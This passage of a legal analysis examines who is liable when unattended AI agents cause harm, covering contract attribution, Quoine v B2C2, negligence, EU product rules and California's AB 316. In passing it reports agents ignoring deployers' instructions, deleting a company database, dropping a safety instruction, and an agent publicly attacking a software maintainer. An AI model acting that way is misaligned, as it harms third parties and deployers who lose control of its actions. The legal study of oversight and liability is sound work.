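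How a deployer objects also matters. Heyneman reportedly said that he could not pay, which is different from saying that the agent had no power to agree, because people who cannot pay a debt usually still owe it. The €4,000 is also ambiguous. If it bought a separate ticket, it is not evidence that he accepted the sponsorship, but if he had called it a first instalment, the organisers could have treated it as acceptance of the whole deal.

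Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts, but a principal who knows that they are missing details and adopts the deal anyway takes the risk of what those details contain. A deployer who approves the monthly total of an agent's purchases without opening the list takes that risk.

### Statutes on automated contracts

Long before today's AI, legislators worried that courts might refuse to enforce contracts between computers because no human had agreed to the terms. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 contains a related rule, and the law firm Baker McKenzie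 thinks the act's definition of an electronic agent is broad enough to include modern AI agents.

These statutes do not settle whether an agent's action counts as its deployer's. The E-SIGN rule applies only if the action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", which in Baker McKenzie's view lets courts decide when attribution is appropriate. Heyneman therefore could not avoid the sponsorship merely because he was asleep, but he could still argue that the agent had exceeded its authority. A court that applied agency law by analogy would consider his instructions. A court that saw the agent as a mere tool might attribute everything it sent to him, which would be harsher on deployers.

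Section 10 of the Uniform Act, which covers errors, would not have helped Heyneman, because his own software made the deal and the other party was a person. The rule mainly protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's machine, such as a customer who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website. The customer can undo the order if the site gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. It is less clear whether the rule covers a shopping agent that enters the wrong quantity on a shop's automated site, because the error must be "made by the individual".

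The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, deals more directly with surprising behaviour. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's actions to the party that uses the system. But the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Heyneman could argue that he had no reason to expect the agent to accept a sponsorship he had told it not to accept. He would also have to show that the businessman should have realised this, which is close to the question of apparent authority. The Model Law is a template for legislatures and has no force until a country enacts it.

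### Quoine v. B2C2

The leading judgment on contracts between unwatched programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program made about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with buyers and sellers. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update that program to match. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Someone had disabled the alert that should have revealed the fault, and the list of open orders shrank over the next six days.

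B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that its director, Maxime Boonen, had largely designed. The program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had added a fallback price so that the program could keep running if there were no orders. It would then offer to sell ether for 10 bitcoin each, though the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

Around midnight on 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from the thin list that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It bought ether for them at the best available price, which was soon B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for more than 3,000 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day. B2C2 sued, because filled orders were irreversible under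 Quoine's terms.

The court held that the programs had formed contracts even though nobody knew about the trades in advance. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which allows a party to escape a contract if it was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew of the mistake. If the other side did not know but should have, a Singapore court can still set the contract aside, provided that side also behaved unconscionably. These rules are hard to apply to a trader who is asleep when the trade happens. If the court considered only what the trader knew at that moment, anyone could avoid the rules by using a program.

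Four of the five judges therefore looked at the programmer's knowledge. Both sides' programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges could trace the programs' actions to the people who wrote them. The judges asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that nobody would accept the offer except by mistake, and whether he was trying to profit from such mistakes. He did not need to foresee the particular mistake. The judges also considered anything the programmer or the person running the program learned before the contract was formed. Someone who discovers a fault and lets the program continue to profit from it cannot rely on having been innocent when they wrote the code.

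B2C2 won under this test. Boonen had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and protect the firm if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. His email showed only what he knew after the trades. The majority also held that the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, rather than about a term of the contracts. Quoine had asked the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face on a trading floor, but the majority called this artificial because the traders had chosen a method that gave them no chance to review the terms.

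Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He objected that the majority's test required Boonen to have predicted these particular trades or believed that every trade at his fallback price must be a mistake. Mance would instead have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He thought the answer was obvious, because Boonen himself had recognised a breakdown as soon as he saw the trades.

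He would have let Quoine cancel the trades because it could reverse them without harming B2C2 or anyone else. A court could have refused to allow this if B2C2's program had already sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer. Quoine's carelessness did not change his view, since the same breakdown could have happened without it, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

Mance's result seems fairer, because B2C2 made a large profit from a fault it recognised at once, though the majority's rule gives traders more certainty that a completed trade will stand. Quoine could have avoided the dispute with a better contract. It had posted a notice saying it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the notice was not part of its agreement with B2C2. Stock exchanges generally handle such errors through cancellation rules and price limits.

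### When no programmer wrote the choice

The majority's reasoning depends on the program doing only what its programmer wrote. The Singapore Court of Appeal noted that B2C2's software could not develop its own responses to changing conditions. People use AI agents for that ability. Nobody at Tasklet decided how much Heyneman's agent should offer for a sponsorship. The trial judge in Quoine had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

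In the Davos case, the businessman stood to gain from the agent's error, so a court could ask what he knew instead of applying the programmer test. Such cases are harder to decide when the agent's deployer stands to gain from the other side's error. Suppose a shopping agent finds a $3,000 camera listed for $30 and orders forty while its deployer is asleep. The seller has made an obvious mistake, but no human on the buyer's side knew about it.

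A court could examine the deployer's knowledge instead of the programmer's. This would be a small step, since the majority already considered what the person running the program knew. A deployer who had told the agent to look for pricing errors would lose the cameras, while one who had asked for a good deal would probably keep all forty. But this approach rewards deployers for knowing little about what their agents do. Examining the developers' knowledge would be worse, because they know nothing about the sale, so almost every buyer would keep the windfall.

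A court could also use what the agent recorded. Agency law normally treats a principal as knowing what a human agent learns on the job. If the agent's log contains a line such as "this price is probably an error, so order quickly", a court could treat the deployer as having known that the price was probably an error. This would fit Gervais and Nay's view that courts can infer intent from behaviour. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect why it acted, and developers would have an incentive to build agents that leave such lines out.

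Mance's test is the best of these for AI agents because nobody has to reconstruct a state of mind to apply it. Any reasonable buyer would recognise a $30 price as a mistake, whether they used an AI agent, used a fixed program or ordered by hand. The test is less useful when there is no clear price to compare against. Ether had a market rate, but 24,000 francs might be an ordinary fee for a sponsorship, so a reasonable person might not notice anything wrong. A deployer like Heyneman would then have to argue that the agent lacked authority.

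The majority's judgment may help deployers somewhat with that argument. The majority said the traders had accepted what their algorithms did, at least as long as the algorithms stayed within their programmed parameters. A spending cap that the software enforces is clearly a parameter, but an instruction in a prompt may not be, because the agent can ignore it, as Heyneman's did. Even if the instruction counts as a parameter, the other side usually cannot see it and may still be able to rely on apparent authority.

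Some companies are dealing with the risk before disputes reach court. American Express has announced that it will protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by the errors of certain AI agents, according to CBS News. That protection would not have helped with a sponsorship agreed by text message. In The Star, Lee suggests letting an agent draft any number of emails but requiring it to check with the user before sending one. If Tasklet had applied the same rule to text messages, it would have left the message unsent until Heyneman woke up and approved it.

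## The care a deployer owes before leaving and while away

Most people harmed by an unattended agent have no contract with its deployer, and it is unclear whether courts will hold deployers liable for software as employers are for employees. Those harmed will therefore usually have to sue for negligence. Being away is not careless in itself, so a court would look at what the deployer arranged before leaving and how they responded to any information that reached them after they left.

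### What the victim has to prove

The victim must show that the deployer owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, and thereby caused them harm.

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of injury or property damage generally owes a duty of care to the people it might harm. But agents mostly cause financial loss, and courts are reluctant to make people pay for purely financial losses to strangers. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered damages for the metal spoiled in its furnace, including the lost profit on it, but not for the profit it lost on metal it could not melt during the outage. A shop that loses a day's sales because a stranger's agent crashed its supplier's website could be denied compensation for the same reason.

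The best-known American test of breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank 21 hours after the man in charge of it had gone ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that omitting a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). He decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, but left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

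Suppose an agent has a one in 500 chance each night of destroying a stranger's records, worth $50,000. The expected loss is $100 a night. A deployer who could prevent this with two minutes' work on the agent's permissions should do so, but need not pay someone $200 a night to watch the screen. Nobody knows the real probabilities this precisely, but spending caps, narrow permissions and automatic stops cost so little that a deployer will find it hard to justify leaving them out. The fact that other deployers leave them out too is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios, although most tugs had none.

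A claim against a plainly careless deployer can still fail if the carelessness didn't cause the harm. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds, so a claim based on the agent's broad access token would be much stronger than one based on an employee's absence from the screen.

### The exact act or the kind of harm

A deployer is normally liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. If the victim had to show that the agent's exact act was foreseeable, almost every claim would fail, because nobody can predict a model's particular actions.

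In the leading British case, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps unattended around an open manhole during a tea break. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords allowed his claim because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

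Judges still have to decide how broadly to describe the harm. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals and caused a reaction nobody knew about. The chemicals erupted and burned a worker. A splash was foreseeable and would also have burned him, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected his claim.

For agents, a sensible description of the risk would combine the power the deployer granted with how its use might go wrong. An agent with permission to delete records may delete the wrong ones, and an agent with a blog may publish something defamatory. The deployer might still not be liable for a quite different kind of harm, for example if an agent tidying a database began sending threats to the database's users.

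A hobbyist who has never read about agents deleting data is still judged by what a reasonable person in their position would have known. California's AB 316 bars deployers from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that the harm was not foreseeable.

### One night in three versions

Dana and Omar sell bicycle parts and share a warehouse and a stock database. At 11 p.m. Dana tells an agent to delete duplicate entries and leaves it to work. At 1 a.m. it begins deleting Omar's entries, because his product codes resemble hers. Suppose a court accepts that Dana owed Omar a duty to protect his records.

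If the exact act had to be foreseeable, Dana would win no matter what precautions she had taken, since she had no reason to expect the agent to confuse the codes. But deleting the wrong entries is an obvious risk of a clean-up, so a court that required only the kind of harm to be foreseeable would go on to examine her precautions.

**Limits set and alerts on.** Dana has set the software to pause the agent after 100 deletions and ring her phone. It rings at 1.10, and she shuts the agent down. Omar spends a day restoring the 100 entries. A court would ask whether 100 was a sensible limit, whether she had tested the pause, and whether she could easily have confined the agent to her own entries. If the database had no setting to confine it, she was probably careful enough, and Omar bears the loss.

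This time Dana's phone rings at 1.10, but the agent does not pause automatically. She reads the warning, assumes it is a false alarm and goes back to sleep. By six the agent has deleted 6,000 entries. A court would ask what the warning said, how many false alarms she had received and how long checking would have taken. She would probably owe Omar for the entries she could have saved by responding, but not for those already deleted, unless it was also careless to run the agent without an automatic pause. OpenAI's staff would face similar questions about the alarm of 27 June, after which they let the hacking test continue. Their reasons would matter, because a wrong decision is not necessarily careless.

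Dana is on a flight to Sydney and can't be reached. She has set no limits or alerts and left nobody else able to stop the agent. Omar notices the deletions at two and emails her, but she doesn't read the message until the next day. Her carelessness came before take-off, so a court would ask whether she could have given a colleague access, set an end time or made the agent stop after an unusual number of deletions. Omar would also have to show that one of these steps would have helped. An automatic stop would have worked while Dana was in the air, but an emergency number would not have helped if nobody answered it.

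A deployer might think it legally safer to have no alerts than to ignore one, because an ignored alert leaves a record. Courts can remove that incentive by treating the lack of an alert as careless where a reasonable person would have set one. The same applies to a deployer who is unexpectedly taken to hospital, since anyone can be out of reach for a few hours.

### What official guidance expects

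Courts can use official guidance as evidence of what reasonable care requires, though it does not bind them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, gives organisations detailed advice on each precaution Dana might have taken.

IMDA wants every agent to have its own identity, tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. This is looser than requiring a named person, because naming a department doesn't identify who will answer an urgent call at night. IMDA also recommends giving an agent's users a human contact in case it malfunctions, but somebody in Omar's position is not a user and might never see the contact details.

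Its advice on permissions is stricter. An agent should have only the tools and data its task requires, and no more access than the person who authorised it has. Organisations should enforce these limits through access controls where possible. In advice on OpenClaw, IMDA warns that instructions in a prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten", as Summer Yue's instruction was.

IMDA's most useful recommendation for absent deployers is that the system should, by default, refuse any action that needs approval when the supervisor is unreachable. The agent then waits, as it would under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard. IMDA also recommends ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, but serious ones may require the agent to stop until a person reviews the problem.

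IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it. An agent handles the safest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A deployer could use the same method to decide which jobs to leave running overnight.

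IMDA advises against leaving OpenClaw unsupervised "for extended periods" but doesn't specify how many hours that means. A fixed limit would be hard to justify, because an agent that may be safe for a week when it can only read files may not be safe for a minute if it can delete a database.

A deployer also controls only their own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A court could hardly blame a deployer for failing to stop a stranger's agent on the open internet, but it could blame them for sending their own agent there with powers it did not need.

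Companies find even their own agents hard to supervise. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten specialists and surveyed 370 executives involved in governing AI. Some specialists feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear owner to switch them off. About 80% of the executives rated automatic blocks on actions that break company policy as critical or highly critical. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they benefit if the problem looks serious. Even so, automatic blocks are useful to an absent deployer because they work when nobody is watching.

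### The European duties

The EU's AI Act makes some of this advice mandatory for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can intervene or stop it.

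These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the duties will not reach many deployers in this field, because they do not cover private, non-professional use, and an agent that tidies a stock database or writes open-source code is not normally high-risk. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, add that the Act does not define the difference between meaningful oversight and rubber-stamping. They also think its division of duties cannot deal with a deployer that is itself an autonomous agent. That seems mistaken, because the Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation using an AI system under its authority,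 so the difficulty is finding that person or organisation.

### Rules at the receiving end

Manita and Amari mainly study how open-source software projects deal with code from AI. They scored six organisations' policies on disclosure, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and reviewers' workload, with up to five points for each topic. LLVM, which makes tools for building programs, scored highest with 20 out of 30. Matplotlib and OpenInfra scored 18, the mathematics library SymPy 12, the Apache Software Foundation 10 and the Linux Foundation 7.

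Of the six policies, only LLVM's and matplotlib's explicitly address agents that act without a human contributor, and both ban them. The other four make "the contributor" responsible without explaining who that is when an agent submits the code. So none of the six really assigns responsibility for an unattended agent. LLVM requires contributors to be able to answer questions about their work during review, which a deployer who is asleep or has lost interest cannot do.

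SymPy adopted its first AI policy only weeks before MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, also submitted code to the project. SymPy's volunteers recognised the account and rejected the code, but found that their policy assumed a human was operating the AI. On 13 February 2026, Manita proposed an amendment to restrict autonomous agents and add a box for contributors to confirm that a human had checked the work. The project closed the proposal without adopting it on 9 March, and the related issue was still open on 7 May. Manita therefore helped to grade a policy he had tried to change, though the policy's assumption of a human operator is plain from its wording.

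SciPy's *AI Policy* and NumPy's *AI Policy* both bar an agent from writing code and submitting it autonomously. SciPy says it largely based its policy on SymPy's.

A project's public ban on agents could help a victim in court, because a deployer who sends an agent into that project will struggle to show that they took reasonable care. But a ban does not identify an anonymous deployer, and matplotlib's did not prevent the attack on Shambaugh.

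### When output outruns review

Requiring a named human to approve an agent's work helps only if that person can understand it. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes organisations where approvers no longer can. It defines a responsibility vacuum as a case where a decision has taken effect but nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it.

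Agents can produce decisions much faster than people can check them. A reviewer who needs 15 minutes to understand a change to a program can check 32 in an eight-hour day. If agents produce 200 changes overnight, the reviewer has less than two and a half minutes for each. They can still click "approve", but they will probably rely on signs such as a green tick from an automated test. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more tests can make this worse, because reviewers look at the ticks instead of the code.

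They offer no measurements, and some tests prevent harm whether or not a reviewer understands the code. But there is evidence that output can overwhelm reviewers. The software project curl ended its reward scheme for security reports in February 2026. According to Manita and Amari, submissions had reached about eight times their normal rate, and none of the AI-generated reports proved valid, whereas historically more than 15% of reports had.

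The argument covers only decisions that are irreversible or where a mistake would be serious. It also assumes that a person must formally approve each decision, that nobody is responsible for whole batches, and that the organisation values speed over careful checking. A company can change all of these conditions. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest slowing the agents down, making someone responsible for a batch or a whole system, or letting the system decide while the company itself accepts liability.

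Negligence law can deal with this better than the word "vacuum" suggests. A court can ask whether the company was careless to give 200 changes a night to a reviewer who could check only 32, without having to find someone who understood change number 147. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Those records could be evidence that the company knew its reviews had become a formality. They could also protect the reviewer, who might otherwise be blamed for signing off on the changes.

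### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and present a theorem that, above a certain level of autonomy, no acceptable division of responsibility exists. They set four conditions for an acceptable division:

1. Only those who helped to cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
2. Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome.
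3. At least one share is large enough to matter.
4. The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns loops in which humans and AI agents influence one another, such as when a doctor corrects a diagnostic program whose results shape the treatment advice she receives. Each AI agent has an autonomy score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of its actions that its supervisor would not approve multiplied by the share of its beliefs that the supervisor cannot infer.

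Let *A* be the lowest score among the AI agents in such loops, and *n* the number of members, human and AI, in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can predict certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − *A*. Under the second condition, no member's share can exceed that figure, so the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*). This total is below 100% if *A* is greater than the "horizon", 1 − 1/*n*. With three members, the horizon is about 0.67. If *A* is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 90%, and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

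The proof depends on three further assumptions:

- Each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of following human wishes and acting on its own. This is a rough description of a language model, which has no separate obedient and independent parts, though the authors argue that small departures do not matter.
- Members can foresee an outcome if and only if they can affect it. This is often false. Someone with read-only access to a log may see trouble coming and be unable to prevent it.
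- The feedback settles into a stable result. It need not, and quarrels that escalate are among the cases where people most want to know who is responsible.

The theorem also requires a human in the loop. Dana does not respond to the agent while she sleeps, so if the two of them are the whole system, the theorem does not apply during that time. MJ Rathbun and Shambaugh did respond to each other and could count as a loop of two. But the proof assumes that nobody outside the loop can affect the outcome, so applying it to that pair would divide all the responsibility between the agent and its victim, leaving none for the deployer who supplied the agent's instructions.

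The mathematics also has a gap. The proof concludes that members cannot predict the outcome because they learn little about one another's behaviour. But if a loop produces the same bad result on 95 nights out of 100, everyone in it can predict that result with 95% confidence, however independent the agents are. A formula in the paper's appendix allows for this base rate, but the limit of 1 − *A* leaves it out.

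None of the paper's three initial examples is above the horizon. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a trading system 0.621, and the horizon for both is 0.67. A government office has no loop. The trading system crosses the horizon only when it is given more autonomy. The paper also reports simulations of 3,000 groups, which tested whether the program matched the theory but did not test the theory against real organisations.

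Even a correct proof would have limited legal importance, because courts do not follow the second condition. A driver who runs a red light may have only a 1% chance of hitting someone, but if he does, he owes the full damages, not 1% of them. When several careless people cause one indivisible injury, many courts let the victim recover the full amount from any of them. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite that rule as a precedent for sharing responsibility above the horizon.

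### When careful use still causes harm

In the first version of Dana's night, she took sensible precautions, and Omar still lost a day's work with nobody to compensate him. Donald Hawthorne writes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may not be an adequate framework for harm that agents cause to third parties if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. IMDA accepts that some risk will always remain after an organisation has limited what its agents can do.

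An economic argument supports the same conclusion. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard, showed in 1980 that a negligence rule encourages people to take care when they do something risky, but not to do it less often. A deployer who takes due care with each agent pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so has no financial reason to run ten agents instead of a hundred. Under strict liability, the deployer would pay for those accidents and would have to decide whether the extra ninety agents were worth it.

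American law imposes strict liability for some activities that stay dangerous despite reasonable care, such as blasting with explosives. But the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm and must not be common. Using an agent to edit a database at night does not create that kind of risk, and it will soon be common, if it is not already.

Defenders of a negligence rule can point out that careful drivers still kill people, yet most legal systems with fault-based rules have not abandoned those rules for that reason. A court can also look beyond the settings a deployer chose and find that it was careless to use an agent for a particular job at all, or to run a hundred agents when ten would have done, although judges seldom examine how often someone does an otherwise ordinary thing. Strict liability would also discourage some useful work, and it would not help a victim if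 the deployer had no money.

Two differences weaken the comparison with driving. Drivers expose one another to similar risks, whereas Shambaugh was not running an agent that might attack MJ Rathbun's deployer. Most drivers must also carry insurance that pays their victims, and no general rule requires deployers to insure. Negligence seems adequate where a mistake is easy to reverse, as it was for Omar. It is much harder to defend when a deployer profits from running many agents and the people those agents harm get nothing in return. A rule modelled on *Bushey*, the drydock case, would be fairer in such cases because it would make deployers pay for their agents' typical failures.

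## Developer liability and laws that bar blaming the AI

An injured person may be unable to recover damages from the deployer, either because the deployer was careful and so isn't liable in negligence, or because it has no money to pay. They may then do better to sue the company that built the agent. A product liability claim can succeed without proof that anyone was careless, if the product was defective and the defect caused the harm.

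### Whether an agent is a product

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect departs from the maker's design, such as a crack in one bottle. A design defect affects every unit, and a failure to warn leaves users unaware of a danger they could have avoided. Claims about agents would mostly concern design or warnings, because every customer receives the same software. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court extended strict liability to injuries to bystanders, who have even less chance than buyers to inspect a product.

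The main American summary of product liability law, from 1998, defines a product chiefly as tangible property, and courts have disagreed about software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims over a chatbot app after her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. By that reasoning, a claim over a deleted database would be easier to bring than one over MJ Rathbun's blog post.

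A bigger obstacle is that American courts generally reject product liability claims for purely financial harm. Sebastian Heyneman therefore could not easily use one to make Tasklet pay for the Davos sponsorship, and would have to rely on his contract with the company.

### When a long unattended run is a defect

Many American courts call a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unsafe. California law can be more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would help a claimant who cannot inspect the model.

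The length of a run is unlikely to be a defect in itself, since many customers buy an agent so that it can work overnight. A claimant has a stronger argument if the agent needed an answer, got no reply and took an irreversible step anyway, because the obvious alternative was to wait, as IMDA recommends. The developer could let customers exempt urgent jobs from waiting.

A plainer fault in Summer Yue's agent was that she couldn't stop it from her phone. A stop button that works outside the model would cost little, and it's hard to think of a benefit that would justify leaving it out.

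Developers will reply that the deployer was careless to leave the agent running or switched off its safeguards. But manufacturers generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and a company that advertises an agent as working while its customers sleep can't claim that leaving it unattended is misuse. Many experienced users turn off step-by-step approval, so a developer would struggle to call that unforeseeable either. The developer could still argue that it offered a safe default and that an informed customer chose otherwise. That argument is stronger when the customer suffers the loss.

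A warning would have helped Yue, who may not have known that her agent could lose a safety instruction when it shortened its record. Scott Shambaugh would not have seen the warning, so it would not have helped him. American law does not treat a warning as a substitute for a reasonably safe design.

### Free software and edited instructions

American strict product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products. It probably doesn't cover a volunteer who publishes an agent for free, though a victim could still try to prove negligence. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but an injured third party has not agreed to the licence.

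A manufacturer can often escape liability if someone altered the product after it left the factory, unless the alteration was foreseeable. OpenClaw invites its users to write a character file and lets the agent rewrite it. Edits to such an agent are foreseeable, so an edit alone should not excuse a company that sold a similar one, though the content of the edit might. If a deployer adds "Don't stand down" and the agent then attacks somebody, the company can argue that the line caused the attack.

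An expert could test this by running the same software and model many times with and without the line. If the agent behaves equally badly either way, the edit probably wasn't the cause. The test requires the original file, the model version and the logs, all of which may be gone by the time a case reaches court.

### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) classifies software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. American courts are divided on whether software is a product. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

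A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In its explanatory recitals, the European Union treats a lapse of concentration as foreseeable use and says that a list of warnings cannot make a defective product safe. A manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Another recital allows a court to find a product defective if losing its internet connection makes it unsafe. A court could reason similarly about an agent that becomes unsafe when it loses contact with its deployer.

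The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
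- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

Developers can rebut these presumptions. They also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at launch or while they still controlled the product. A developer that can send updates keeps control, so it can't rely on what was known at launch. It also can't exclude liability to the victim by contract, or reduce what it owes by blaming a careless deployer.

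The directive also helps victims find a defendant. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or authorised representative. If no responsible company in the EU has been identified, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one or its own supplier within a month. These rules lead victims to whoever supplied the agent, not to an anonymous person who is running it.

The directive exempts free software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a paid product is liable for its defects, and software supplied in exchange for personal data is generally covered. Someone who substantially modifies a product can become its manufacturer, but only if they then supply it or put it into service commercially. A hobbyist who edits OpenClaw's character file at home does neither. For an agent like MJ Rathbun, the directive may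 therefore apply to neither the volunteers who wrote the software nor the person who configured it. That would leave the companies that supplied the models, and the victim would have to show that a model was itself defective.

### Losses the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and loss of data that is not used professionally. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

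These limits would exclude nearly every incident described so far. PocketOS and Hugging Face are companies. Heyneman's loss was financial, Matt Robb's was a loss of privacy, and Derek Mobley's complaint against Workday concerns discrimination. Shambaugh would need a medically recognised injury. Yue might have a claim if the inbox was purely private and she had to pay to restore the emails, but not if she also used it for work. The directive eases the burden of proof for technology that makes proof hard, but it covers little of the damage that agents have done so far. Its limits will matter less as agents start to control heating, cars and medical equipment.

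Each member state has to pass its own law by 9 December 2026. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so. Twelve more states had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany was then among the twelve, and Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that its new law takes effect on 9 December. In a state that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and must rely on existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

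The AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal that the European Commission put forward in 2022, would have made fault-based claims against deployers easier to prove. For example, if a deployer had failed to monitor a high-risk system as its instructions required, a court could have presumed that the failure caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who sue deployers for carelessness therefore still depend on each country's own rules of proof.

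### Blaming the chatbot

The Canadian ruling on Air Canada's chatbot involved Jake Moffatt, who looked for a flight on the airline's website after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. A page it linked to contradicted this, and the airline refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot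 or a fixed page, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

The Air Canada decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. Its reasoning also covers fewer cases than its reputation suggests, because it relied on Air Canada having invited customers to trust its website. MJ Rathbun's deployer had not invited Shambaugh to rely on anything.

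California's legislature pre-emptively barred a similar argument with AB 316, in force since January 2026. The law applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm. Section 1714.46, as recorded in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), bars them from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They may still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, or someone else's fault.

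The excluded argument comes from an old rule about intervening causes, under which a careless person may escape liability if an independent event breaks the chain between their act and the injury. A deployer might have argued that the agent's decision was such an event. The California State Assembly's legislative analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), calls the bill "largely preemptive" because no court had yet tested this defence.

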